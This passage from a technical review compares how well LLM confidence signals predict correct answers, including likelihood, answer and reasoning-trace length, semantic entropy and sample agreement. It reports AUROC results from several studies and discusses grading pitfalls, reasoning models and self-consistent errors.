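Firmly held errors can make the best achievable AUROC higher than the formula's value. If a model knows 40% of the answers and is firmly wrong about the rest, it never guesses, and a signal could in principle separate correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. The formula would still give 0.75. It is therefore a useful guide for interpreting a low AUROC, but not a strict upper bound.

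### Controls for misleading results

Even with a correct grader, a test can mislead in many ways. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes several that its researchers ran into while testing whether a small model's semantic entropy can show when to pass a question to a larger model.

They first compared entropy with question difficulty as a predictor of errors. On artificial arithmetic problems, entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which requires no model, scored 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, entropy scored 0.871, while the number of steps in the reference solution scored 0.649. Entropy therefore predicted errors much better than difficulty did on GSM8K but not consistently better on the arithmetic, even though its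 own scores were similar on both.

The two arithmetic runs used the same questions and models, so the gap of 0.037 between them came only from drawing new samples. The researchers decided to ignore differences below about 0.04. Small pilots were much less reliable. Token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.857 with 15 questions but 0.43, slightly worse than chance, with 96.

The choice of what to predict also made a large difference. On GSM8K, entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for whether the small model was wrong, but only 0.734 for whether escalating to the large model would fix the answer. Escalating doesn't help when both models fail, yet the small model's entropy may be just as high then as when the large model would succeed.

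Some benchmarks leave too little room for any confidence score to show a useful improvement. On the arithmetic problems, always using the large model gave 65.6% accuracy, and a router that always chose the right model would have reached only 67.7%. The gap was larger on GSM8K, where the corresponding figures were 48.4% and 57.2%.

The researchers also compared selecting questions to escalate by entropy with selecting the same number at random. On GSM8K, escalating the 56% of questions with the highest entropy gave 52.8% accuracy, against 43.5% for random selection. Selecting by entropy was also more accurate than using the large model for every question, because the small model was sometimes right where the large one was wrong.

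But the small model had to answer every question ten times before it could be routed. If one answer from the large model costs as much as 12 from the small one, sending 56% of questions to the large model brings the total to 10 + 0.56 × 12, or about 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for always using the large model. With five samples, routing cost 11.6 units and was 52.0% accurate, slightly cheaper than the large model alone and still more accurate.

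For the last control, the researchers predicted in advance where a method would fail. The method, which takes less compute, looks up similar past questions and checks whether the large model got them right. On the arithmetic problems, it predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908. However, similar questions there were nearly always equally difficult (rank correlation 0.98), so the method was probably just looking up difficulty. The wording of a GSM8K question is a much weaker guide to its difficulty, so the researchers expected the method to fail there, and its AUROC was 0.518, close to the chance level of 0.5.

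### What to report

Any test of a new confidence score should include answer length alone as a baseline, on the same answers and with the same grader. A score that doesn't predict correctness better than length does may only be measuring length. A useful second check is to regress the score on length and test whether the residual still predicts correctness.

The answer rate, the share of responses from which the grader could extract a valid answer, should be reported with the accuracy. In Althoubi's test, 7% of Gemma 3 12B's responses on GPQA-Diamond didn't match any of the options. The model's accuracy was 35.9% with these responses counted as wrong and 38.6% with them excluded. They also tended to be longer, so counting them as wrong can make length look more informative about correctness than it is.

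Results need confidence intervals. One can compute a 95% interval by resampling whole questions with all their answers, as in the stability check for clusters, recomputing the AUROC each time, and taking the middle 95% of a few thousand such values. Even with 250 questions, the interval for the GSM8K result of 0.871 ran from 0.820 to 0.915. To compare two scores, it's best to compute both AUROCs on each resample and report an interval for their difference.

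Finally, the report should show how well the score works for a real decision, such as which answers to accept. *PredictaBoard* (2025) uses the share of questions that a system can answer while keeping its error rate below 5%, 10% or 20%. On A to H with a 10% limit, a threshold on average NLL accepts half of the answers, while a threshold on length accepts one in eight. *The Cost of Reasoning* uses a measure based on the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong, which is suitable when the number of errors that reach users matters. For either measure, the threshold should be chosen using the tuning questions.

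## How well likelihood and length predict correct answers

In recent tests, likelihood and length usually predict correct answers with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8. That is well above chance, but a wrong answer still often looks more certain than a right one. The result depends heavily on the task. The AUROC for length alone has ranged from 0.521 on multiple-choice questions to 0.965 on competition mathematics.

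### Short factual answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests likelihood, clustering and length on the same answers. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. For each question, each model gave one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4o mini graded, and ten more at temperature 1 for the scores that need several samples. Length-normalised entropy is the mean of the samples' average NLLs. Three other scores use only length: the length of one answer, the mean length of the samples, and the standard deviation of their lengths.

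The table shows the AUROC of each score when the prompt included five example questions with short answers.

| Score | Llama: NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Mean | Mistral: NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.826 | 0.784 | 0.632 | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.732 | 0.717 | 0.829 | 0.759 | 0.619 | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.659 |
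| Semantic entropy | 0.730 | 0.741 | 0.849 | 0.773 | 0.734 | 0.698 | 0.765 | 0.732 |
| Length of one answer | 0.686 | 0.687 | 0.640 | 0.671 | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.729 | 0.693 |
| Mean length | 0.730 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| SD of length | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.751 | 0.577 | 0.589 | 0.665 | 0.610 |

In the paper's own results, semantic entropy has a higher mean than every length statistic for both models, despite the paper's claim that simple length statistics rival or exceed sophisticated detectors such as semantic entropy. Of the table's 18 comparisons between semantic entropy and a length statistic, semantic entropy scores higher in 16, ties in one and scores lower in one. The gap is wider without example answers in the prompt, where semantic entropy has a mean of 0.760 on Llama and 0.712 on Mistral, against 0.680 and 0.645 for the best length statistic.

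Length can predict correct answers better than likelihood, depending on the model. For Mistral, mean length outperforms both perplexity and length-normalised entropy on all three sets of questions, but for Llama, perplexity outperforms every length statistic on every set. It is also hard to know in advance which length statistic to use, because the standard deviation is the best of the three length statistics for Llama and the worst for Mistral.

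The two models may differ because perplexity tends to rise with length for Llama (correlation 0.84) and fall with length for Mistral (−0.42). Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length would make perplexity a better predictor of correctness for Llama and a worse one for Mistral.

Another reason for caution about the weaker scores is that none of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full results is below 0.5. Several scores carry almost no information, so chance should have put a few AUROCs below 0.5. Each score's direction may have been chosen after the labels were known, which is impossible with ungraded answers.

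Santilli and colleagues, by contrast, found that length ranked last when judge models graded the answers. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because their baselines used the length of a single answer, which is also the weakest score in the table for Llama. Mean length and the standard deviation of length do better there, but they need ten samples, as semantic entropy does. Santilli and colleagues also asked for one-sentence answers, which probably kept lengths similar, while *The Illusion of Progress* asked for the briefest possible answers and the models often gave longer ones.

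Refusals may also have improved length's results, because the paper counts them as wrong. When the prompt included the example answers, Llama refused 692 NQ-Open questions and 924 SQuAD questions, about 27% of its wrong answers on each set. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a name or a date, so length would identify many refusals as wrong. But a refusal is easy to recognise without a confidence score. Mistral refused far less often, so refusals can't explain its results.

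### How much the grader matters

*The Illusion of Progress* also graded every answer by word overlap, using ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.3. The next table gives the mean AUROC over the three sets of questions, this time without example answers in the prompt.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
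| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Length of one answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Mean length | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |
| SD of length | 0.711 | 0.675 | 0.556 | 0.530 |

The length of one answer is the best score in the table for both models when answers are graded with ROUGE-L, but it drops more than any other score when they are graded by the judge. This is because answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below ROUGE-L's pass mark, whether or not they were right. Only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers passed ROUGE-L, while 39.0% passed the judge, so most of the answers that the judge accepted must have failed ROUGE-L.

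The paper's most quoted figure is a 45.9% drop for Mistral's perplexity on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is relative to the lower value. The drop is 31% when measured from the starting value, as is usual.

Example answers reduced the problem for Llama, whose accuracy on NQ-Open was then 28.1% by ROUGE-L and 29.2% by the judge. Its mean AUROC for perplexity was almost the same under both graders (0.783 and 0.784). Mistral kept writing longer answers, and its mean AUROC for perplexity still fell from 0.777 under ROUGE-L to 0.635 under the judge.

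To check the graders, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. Their labels agreed much better with the judge (0.723) than with ROUGE-L (0.142). The sample reportedly consisted of answers on which the two graders disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often ROUGE-L fails on ordinary answers. However, both graders have a recall of 0.957, which doesn't fit that description. If they had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have caught each error, and their recalls would add up to 1. Either the sample also included answers on which they agreed, or one of the figures is wrong.

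In a final experiment, the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. After four repetitions, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The paper doesn't name the confidence score behind these figures, though two of the three starting values match those of perplexity under ROUGE-L. Repetition lengthens an answer and lowers its ROUGE-L score, so a length-sensitive confidence score will agree better with the ROUGE-L grades. The experiment shows how easily an AUROC measured this way can be inflated, but it doesn't show that long answers are wrong.

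### The length of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a long trace before answering, so the length of their output can vary more. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), Devic, Peale and colleagues tested whether answers with shorter traces are more often correct. They compared four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets at temperature 0, and another model graded the answers.

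For comparison, the researchers used three prompts that ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. They also tried adding this stated confidence to shortness, after converting each to a z-score over all the responses to a dataset. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the ten datasets and three prompts.

| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
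| Qwen2.5 (no reasoning training) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |

In the reasoning models, trace length predicts correct answers about as well as asking the model how confident it is, and it needs no change to the prompt. The sum of trace length and stated confidence was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 combinations of reasoning model, dataset and prompt, so the two signals must carry partly different information. Computing the sum requires a pool of responses but no correctness labels.

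The averages don't show how much results differ between datasets. Across the four reasoning models and three prompts, the AUROC of trace length ranged from 0.723 to 0.851 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.554 to 0.638 on SuperGPQA, a hard set of graduate-level questions. Devic and colleagues warn that length may work poorly where models are rarely right.

The limit of 4,096 generated tokens, which is low for a reasoning model, could also have contributed. A trace that reaches the limit before giving an answer is among the longest and is very unlikely to be correct. If the test kept such traces, length would look more informative than it is for completed answers.

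### Difficulty and training bias

Devic and colleagues tested whether trace length predicts correctness only because hard questions need more reasoning and also produce more errors. They gave OpenThinker2 a set of 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Correct traces got longer as the rating rose, but trace length still predicted correctness better than chance among problems with the same rating, including the hardest ones.

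This control depends on how accurate the difficulty ratings are. A problem that is easy for GPT-4o may be hard for OpenThinker2, in which case length would still be measuring difficulty for OpenThinker2. Separating length from difficulty matters when choosing among several answers to one question, but not when only deciding which answers to check.

Another possible cause is that GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models, divides the reward or penalty for each response by its length. A longer wrong response therefore gets a smaller penalty per token, which could teach a model to write more when it is wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division.

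Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics for about 200 steps, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. The mean AUROC of length over the ten datasets rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with Dr. GRPO. Since Dr. GRPO lacks GRPO's quirk, the quirk isn't necessary for the signal to appear. But a gain of about 0.03 is much smaller than the gains in the 32-billion-parameter models, so this experiment doesn't explain most of the effect. The gain also varied by dataset. With Dr. GRPO, the AUROC of length rose from 0.538 to 0.683 on TriviaQA but fell on a set of questions about people's incomes.

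The results from the larger models are also inconclusive. OpenThinker2 and iw-SFT learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning of their own, and could have inherited a link between length and error from it.

### Words that mark hesitation

Devic and colleagues give a central role to what they call forking tokens, where the next-token distribution usually has high entropy and the text could easily have continued differently. Many are words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". The researchers counted how often the 50 highest-entropy tokens appeared in each trace. In the reasoning models they examined, the median rank correlation between this count and trace length was above 0.8.

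For OpenThinker2, the count had a mean AUROC of 0.738 over the ten datasets, compared with 0.728 for trace length. Adding the two gave 0.739. A single token, usually "maybe", reached 0.724, though the researchers used the correctness labels to pick the best token for each dataset. The probability of the whole sequence did slightly better than all of these, at 0.744, though much of that signal may also have come from length.

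Althoubi tested whether hesitations predict errors independently of trace length, using Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The count of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi residualised the count on length using ranks rather than a linear fit. At least for this model and benchmark, the count added no useful information beyond length.

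Hesitation may still matter. If "wait" often starts another page of reasoning, hesitation makes the trace longer, so controlling for length also removes the effect of hesitation. In practice, though, counting tokens is simpler than maintaining a list of hesitation words.

Word lists may also transfer badly. *U-Space* counted words such as "ambiguous", "unclear" and "doubtful" in the traces of newer models. The AUROC was 0.559 for Gemma 4, 0.604 for Qwen3.5 and 0.634 for Magistral, lower than the AUROC of trace length. At most about a third of Gemma 4's traces contained any word on the list, and on TriviaQA only 4% did. The words on the list are more formal than "maybe" and "wait", so this isn't a direct test of forking tokens.

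### Does length need reasoning training?

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training fundamentally changes the relationship between trace length and accuracy. Althoubi's results suggest otherwise. He tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. He also tested two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning training, for a total of eight models if each Qwen3 mode is counted separately.

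Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, which gave 74,944 samples in total. MATH-500 and two sets of contest problems, AIME and AMC, require a worked-out answer, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice. Each response could be up to 32,768 tokens long. An exact-match grader checked only the final number or letter, so a response's length couldn't directly affect its grade.

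| Model | Reasoning | AUROC of length on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 0.929 |
| Olmo 3 7B | yes | 0.897 |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | 0.893 |
| Qwen3 8B | on | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 32B | on | 0.865 |
| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 0.857 |
| Qwen3 32B | off | 0.854 |
| Qwen3 8B | off | 0.838 |

The mean is 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more informative with reasoning, and he reports that the prediction failed. But within each Qwen3 pair, length did slightly better with reasoning, by 0.030 and 0.011. Those differences are small compared with the change in length, as Qwen3-8B wrote about 5,250 tokens per problem with reasoning and 1,200 without.

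He attributes the disagreement to the form of the answer. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended mathematics benchmarks, but from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, which is close to what Devic and colleagues found. Even an ordinary model writes out its steps when it solves a mathematics problem, and a harder problem needs more steps. When an ordinary model answers a knowledge question, it may write about the same amount whether or not its answer is correct.

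The guessing ceiling also holds down the AUROC on multiple-choice questions, while Gemma's long unusable answers probably raised it somewhat.

The form of the answer can't be the whole explanation, because two of the ten datasets that Devic and colleagues used, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for free-form answers, and length predicted correctness better for OpenThinker2 than for ordinary Qwen2.5 on both. The mean AUROC of length was 0.836 rather than 0.658 on TriviaQA, and 0.734 rather than 0.572 on NonambigQA. Both models answered the same questions in the same form, so the difference must have another cause.

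It seems to matter more whether the response has room to get longer when the model is unsure. One of Devic and colleagues' results supports this. With the two prompts that asked for one answer and a confidence, the length of ordinary Qwen2.5's responses had an AUROC of 0.608 on TriviaQA. With the third prompt, which asked for up to five guesses, the AUROC rose to 0.759 without any reasoning training. Reasoning training probably has a similar effect on questions that a model would otherwise answer in a few words, while response length already varies on mathematics problems. On this reading, both sets of results are right, but neither reasoning training nor an open-ended answer is necessary for length to predict correctness.

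### Length on new benchmarks

Length's AUROC fell more than that of other signals when Althoubi tested on the other four benchmarks instead of MATH-500. It fell for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Agreement's AUROC fell for seven models, by up to 0.167, while the log-probability signal's AUROC rose for six.

Length is less informative on the other benchmarks taken together than on mathematics. This isn't quite a failure to transfer in the usual sense, because raw length has no settings to fit. Of the 671 problems in the other benchmarks, 498 are multiple-choice, so much of the fall probably reflects the weakness of length on that kind of question. A good result on mathematics is still a poor guide to how length will perform on a mixed stream of questions.

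### Comparing traces of the same length

A likelihood score can predict correct answers well simply because it correlates with length. *U-Space* checks for this by sorting the responses into ten groups of similar length, computing the AUROC within each group and averaging the results. It covers three reasoning models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, which are newer than the models in the studies above. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the researchers excluded truncated responses.

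| Score | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average NLL | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 |

Matching on length removes most of the variation in trace length, so the AUROC of trace length necessarily falls to nearly 0.5. The AUROCs of average NLL and semantic entropy hardly change, so their signal is mostly independent of length. TokUR makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures the effect on its predictions. It had the highest AUROC of the existing methods before matching, but fell below average NLL, mean token entropy and semantic entropy afterwards.

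U-Lens, the paper's own method, multiplies mean token entropy by a reading of the model's internal state at the end of the trace, along directions associated with words for doubt and certainty. It was the best method tested, but it beat plain mean token entropy by less than 0.04 in both columns, and it requires access to the model's internals.

The results also give little reason to sample repeatedly with these models. Semantic entropy needed ten answers and beat the average NLL of one trace by only about 0.01. The gap was larger in the short-answer results for Mistral, where semantic entropy beat perplexity by almost 0.10.

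Grouping by length can't rule out other differences between the traces. *U-Space* also uses a more direct check, which keeps the question and answer fixed and pads the reasoning with irrelevant filler. The answer's correctness doesn't change, so any change in the confidence score must come from the added text.

### Likelihood after a reasoning trace

The probability of the final answer is harder to interpret when a reasoning trace comes first. Althoubi fitted a linear model that predicts correctness from six standardised signals, including agreement, length and the log-probability of the answer's tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the weight was −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on. The weight was also negative for both Olmo 3 models, but positive for both Gemma 3 models.

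Althoubi's explanation is that the earlier text in a trace often determines the answer before the trace states it, so the final log-probability measures how strongly that text favors the answer, not whether the answer is right.

A negative weight on log-probability means that higher log-probability went with more errors among answers with the same values on the other five signals. It doesn't show that the same is true when log-probability is used alone. Agreement had by far the largest weight in most of the models and probably accounted for much of the information it shares with log-probability. The fits also have no confidence intervals. Lower entropy of the answer's tokens, a closely related signal, still weakly predicted correct answers for all four Qwen3 versions on MATH-500, with AUROCs of 0.586 to 0.618.

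Token entropy was also unstable. For Olmo 3 32B, its AUROC was 0.803 on one set of mathematics problems, AIME, but 0.389 on another, MATH-500, which is worse than chance. Entropy over the eight sampled answers was much steadier, with a mean AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model. For reasoning models, it therefore seems safer to measure how much the final answers vary than to use token entropy.

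### Combining signals

Even if likelihood, length and agreement each carry some information, combining them may not predict correct answers better than agreement alone. Althoubi fitted his six-signal model on MATH-500 and compared it with agreement alone. The combination raised the mean AUROC by 0.012 over all five benchmarks, but changed it by −0.0003 on the four that were not used to fit it. AUROC rose for three language models, by as much as 0.030, and fell for five, by as much as 0.039.

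Fitting the weights on one mathematics benchmark is a severe test, because length is a different kind of signal on multiple-choice questions. Training examples from several types of task might give better weights. The combination that Devic and colleagues tried has no fitted weights, which may be why it worked on nearly every dataset. It also had more room to improve, since it combined two moderate signals, whereas Althoubi started from agreement, whose AUROC was already between 0.845 and 0.898.

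A larger study suggests that more varied training data isn't enough either. For *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 traces from six open reasoning models, with 4 to 33 billion parameters, answering questions in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. They trained confidence estimators on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets and tested them on six others.

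| Estimator | AUROC | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Classifier on token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Best for ranking: a text classifier that reads the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Best for calibration: the same, with the trace's structure | 0.670 | 0.148 |

Even the best estimator ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one only about two times in three. An average calibration error of 0.148 is large for medicine or law. Calibration was especially poor on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, where accuracy hardly rose with predicted confidence for nearly all the methods.

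More complex classifiers didn't reliably help. A network that modelled the links between reasoning steps ranked answers about as well as a much simpler one, with AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.653. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suspect that the information available to the classifiers limited their performance. They left out methods based on repeated sampling because generating many long traces would have taken too much computation, so the study can't show whether agreement between sampled answers would have predicted correctness better in these fields.

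### Using the signals to weight votes

A confidence signal can rank answers well but rarely change which answer is chosen. Althoubi tested this with votes among eight answers, weighting the votes by each of his six signals separately or by the fitted combination. He compared these seven methods with a plain majority vote on eight models and five benchmarks, making 280 comparisons.

None of the tests showed a significant improvement after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, while chance alone would produce up to 14. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 64,566 of 65,576 cases (98.5%). Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the other 43.7% of those cases, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

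Weighting votes by confidence rarely changes the result because the leading answer usually has several more votes than the next one. If six traces end in 12 and two end in 15, each trace for 15 would need more than three times the weight of each trace for 12 for 15 to win. Weighting can decide a close vote, but few votes are close when eight answers are sampled.

The result applies to weighting a small number of votes, not to methods such as DistriVoting that discard traces before the vote. With only eight traces, though, DistriVoting's mixture filter did no better than keeping a fixed half of them. Plain voting is therefore a reasonable default for the usual eight or ten samples, and likelihood and length are more useful for deciding which questions need further checking.

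## When a model repeats the same wrong answer

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in all ten samples when asked for the capital of Australia. The answers form one meaning cluster, so agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, just as they would be if all ten answers were "Canberra". Chen and colleagues make this point in their conference slides with three identical "Sydney" answers. Drawing more samples would not change these scores, because the model would keep answering "Sydney".

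Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model's greedy answer and fifteen answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing, as judged by bidirectional entailment. They call every other wrong answer an inconsistent error. Chance partly determines how an error is classified under this strict definition, since a model that gives its usual wrong answer 95% of the time will do so fifteen times in a row only 46% of the time. The low temperature, however, makes repetition more likely, so more errors count as self-consistent.

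### How common these errors are

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked separately at questions where all of a model's sampled answers fell in one meaning cluster. Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong 44% of the time on a set of short factual questions in Chinese and 25% of the time on TriviaQA. For a larger model from Baidu, the figures were 23% and 14%.

The rate can be high on hard questions even for a strong model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that students on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with fifty samples per question at temperature 1. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For 28% of the questions, every student who tried them got a confident error, even though the students wrote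 their own prompts. Some of these errors may be due to faults in the benchmark, as Ding found that a minority of questions looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

GPT-4.1's sampled answers also agreed with each other more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82 on average), but GPT-4.1 was not more accurate. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for the mini model.

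Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The number of inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but the sampled answers all agreed in a greater share of them.

### How the usual signals do

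Tan and colleagues tested which signals can detect these errors by building two test sets for each combination of four models and two question sets. Both test sets contained correct answers, but one added self-consistent errors and the other added the same number of inconsistent errors. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the eight combinations. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. A probe is a small neural network trained on graded answers to predict correctness from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

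| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. If every error in the test has an entropy of zero, no correct answer can have a lower entropy, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. It falls below 0.5 when some correct answers have an entropy above zero. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.461 for self-consistent errors and 0.882 for inconsistent ones.

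The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those signals to fail. Average log-probability does only slightly better than chance, which makes sense because a model that keeps producing the same answer usually gives it a high probability.

An ordinary test mixes both kinds of error. If *s* is the share of errors that are self-consistent, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

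$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - s)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{inconsistent}} + s\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{self-consistent}}$$

With the table's values for semantic entropy, the overall score is 0.84 if a tenth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 if half are. A method can therefore score well overall and still fail completely on one kind of error. The score will also tend to fall as models improve, if the trend Tan and colleagues found continues.

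### When wrong answers coincide

Full agreement is the extreme case. Althoubi measures a milder form, the tendency of a model's wrong answers to a question to match each other. If *n* of the sampled answers are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

The index is the probability that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Answers A to H include four wrong ones, three "Sydney" and one "Melbourne", so the index is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. It would be 1 if all four were "Sydney" and 0 if they named four different cities. You need to know which answers are wrong to compute the index, so it is useful for studying a model but can't serve as a confidence signal for new questions.

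The table shows the index for the two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and on, averaged over questions where at least two of the eight answers were wrong.

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
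| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten increases would be about one in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because both models answered the same questions. Also, only six of the ten confidence intervals exclude zero.

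Reasoning may help the model answer the easier questions correctly, in which case the two averages would cover different sets of questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions where the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124.

Reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which this matters. Althoubi counted the questions where at most three of the eight answers were right, because the spread of the wrong answers can decide the vote there. Their share fell in all ten comparisons, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The count includes questions with no right answers, where voting cannot help. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on MATH-500 voting gained about a quarter of the accuracy still available for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

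Agreement became a slightly worse confidence signal when reasoning was turned on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks. These values are still high, so agreement can remain useful on average even when a model's errors are more concentrated.

### Is it all just clustering?

Chen and colleagues argue that most uncertainty methods are forms of clustering and so can't measure truth. Repeated errors are central to their argument. Semantic entropy explicitly sorts answers into clusters. Other methods build a network of similar answers and estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian, as spectral clustering does. They argue that P(True) tests whether an answer falls in a region of the model's internal states that the model associates with high belief.

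The argument is weakest for P(True). The evidence is a plot of one model's hidden states, in which answers with high and low P(True) form separate groups. But P(True) is computed from those hidden states, so some separation is expected. A perfect truth detector inside the model could produce the same plot.

Chen and colleagues also object that the scores depend on arbitrary settings. They cite earlier work in which the number of samples, the entailment threshold, the temperature and the wording of the prompt all changed the results. They want researchers to report performance over a range of settings instead of only the best one, which would make comparisons fairer. Some sensitivity is unavoidable, though, since any model will give consistent answers at a temperature near zero.

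Their own experiment compares which science questions three methods flag as most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B. It measures the overlap between two lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last row is calculated for two random lists.

| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and network eigenvalues | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
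| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Network eigenvalues and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

The overlap is low, and for semantic entropy and P(True) it is not far above chance. Anyone who sends the most uncertain tenth of questions to a human would send mostly different questions depending on the method. The low overlap is also some evidence against the claim that the methods all measure the same thing, since their lists should then be more alike.

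Chen and colleagues exempt several kinds of method from their argument, including token-level entropy and perplexity, groups of independently trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels. But average log-probability, which involves no clustering, also did badly on self-consistent errors, so clustering can't fully explain the failure. A more likely explanation is that all the evidence comes from a single model, which has learned the wrong answer.

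Faulting semantic entropy for missing consistent errors is unfair, because Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect only arbitrary ones. In the University of Oxford's 2024 announcement of the work, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

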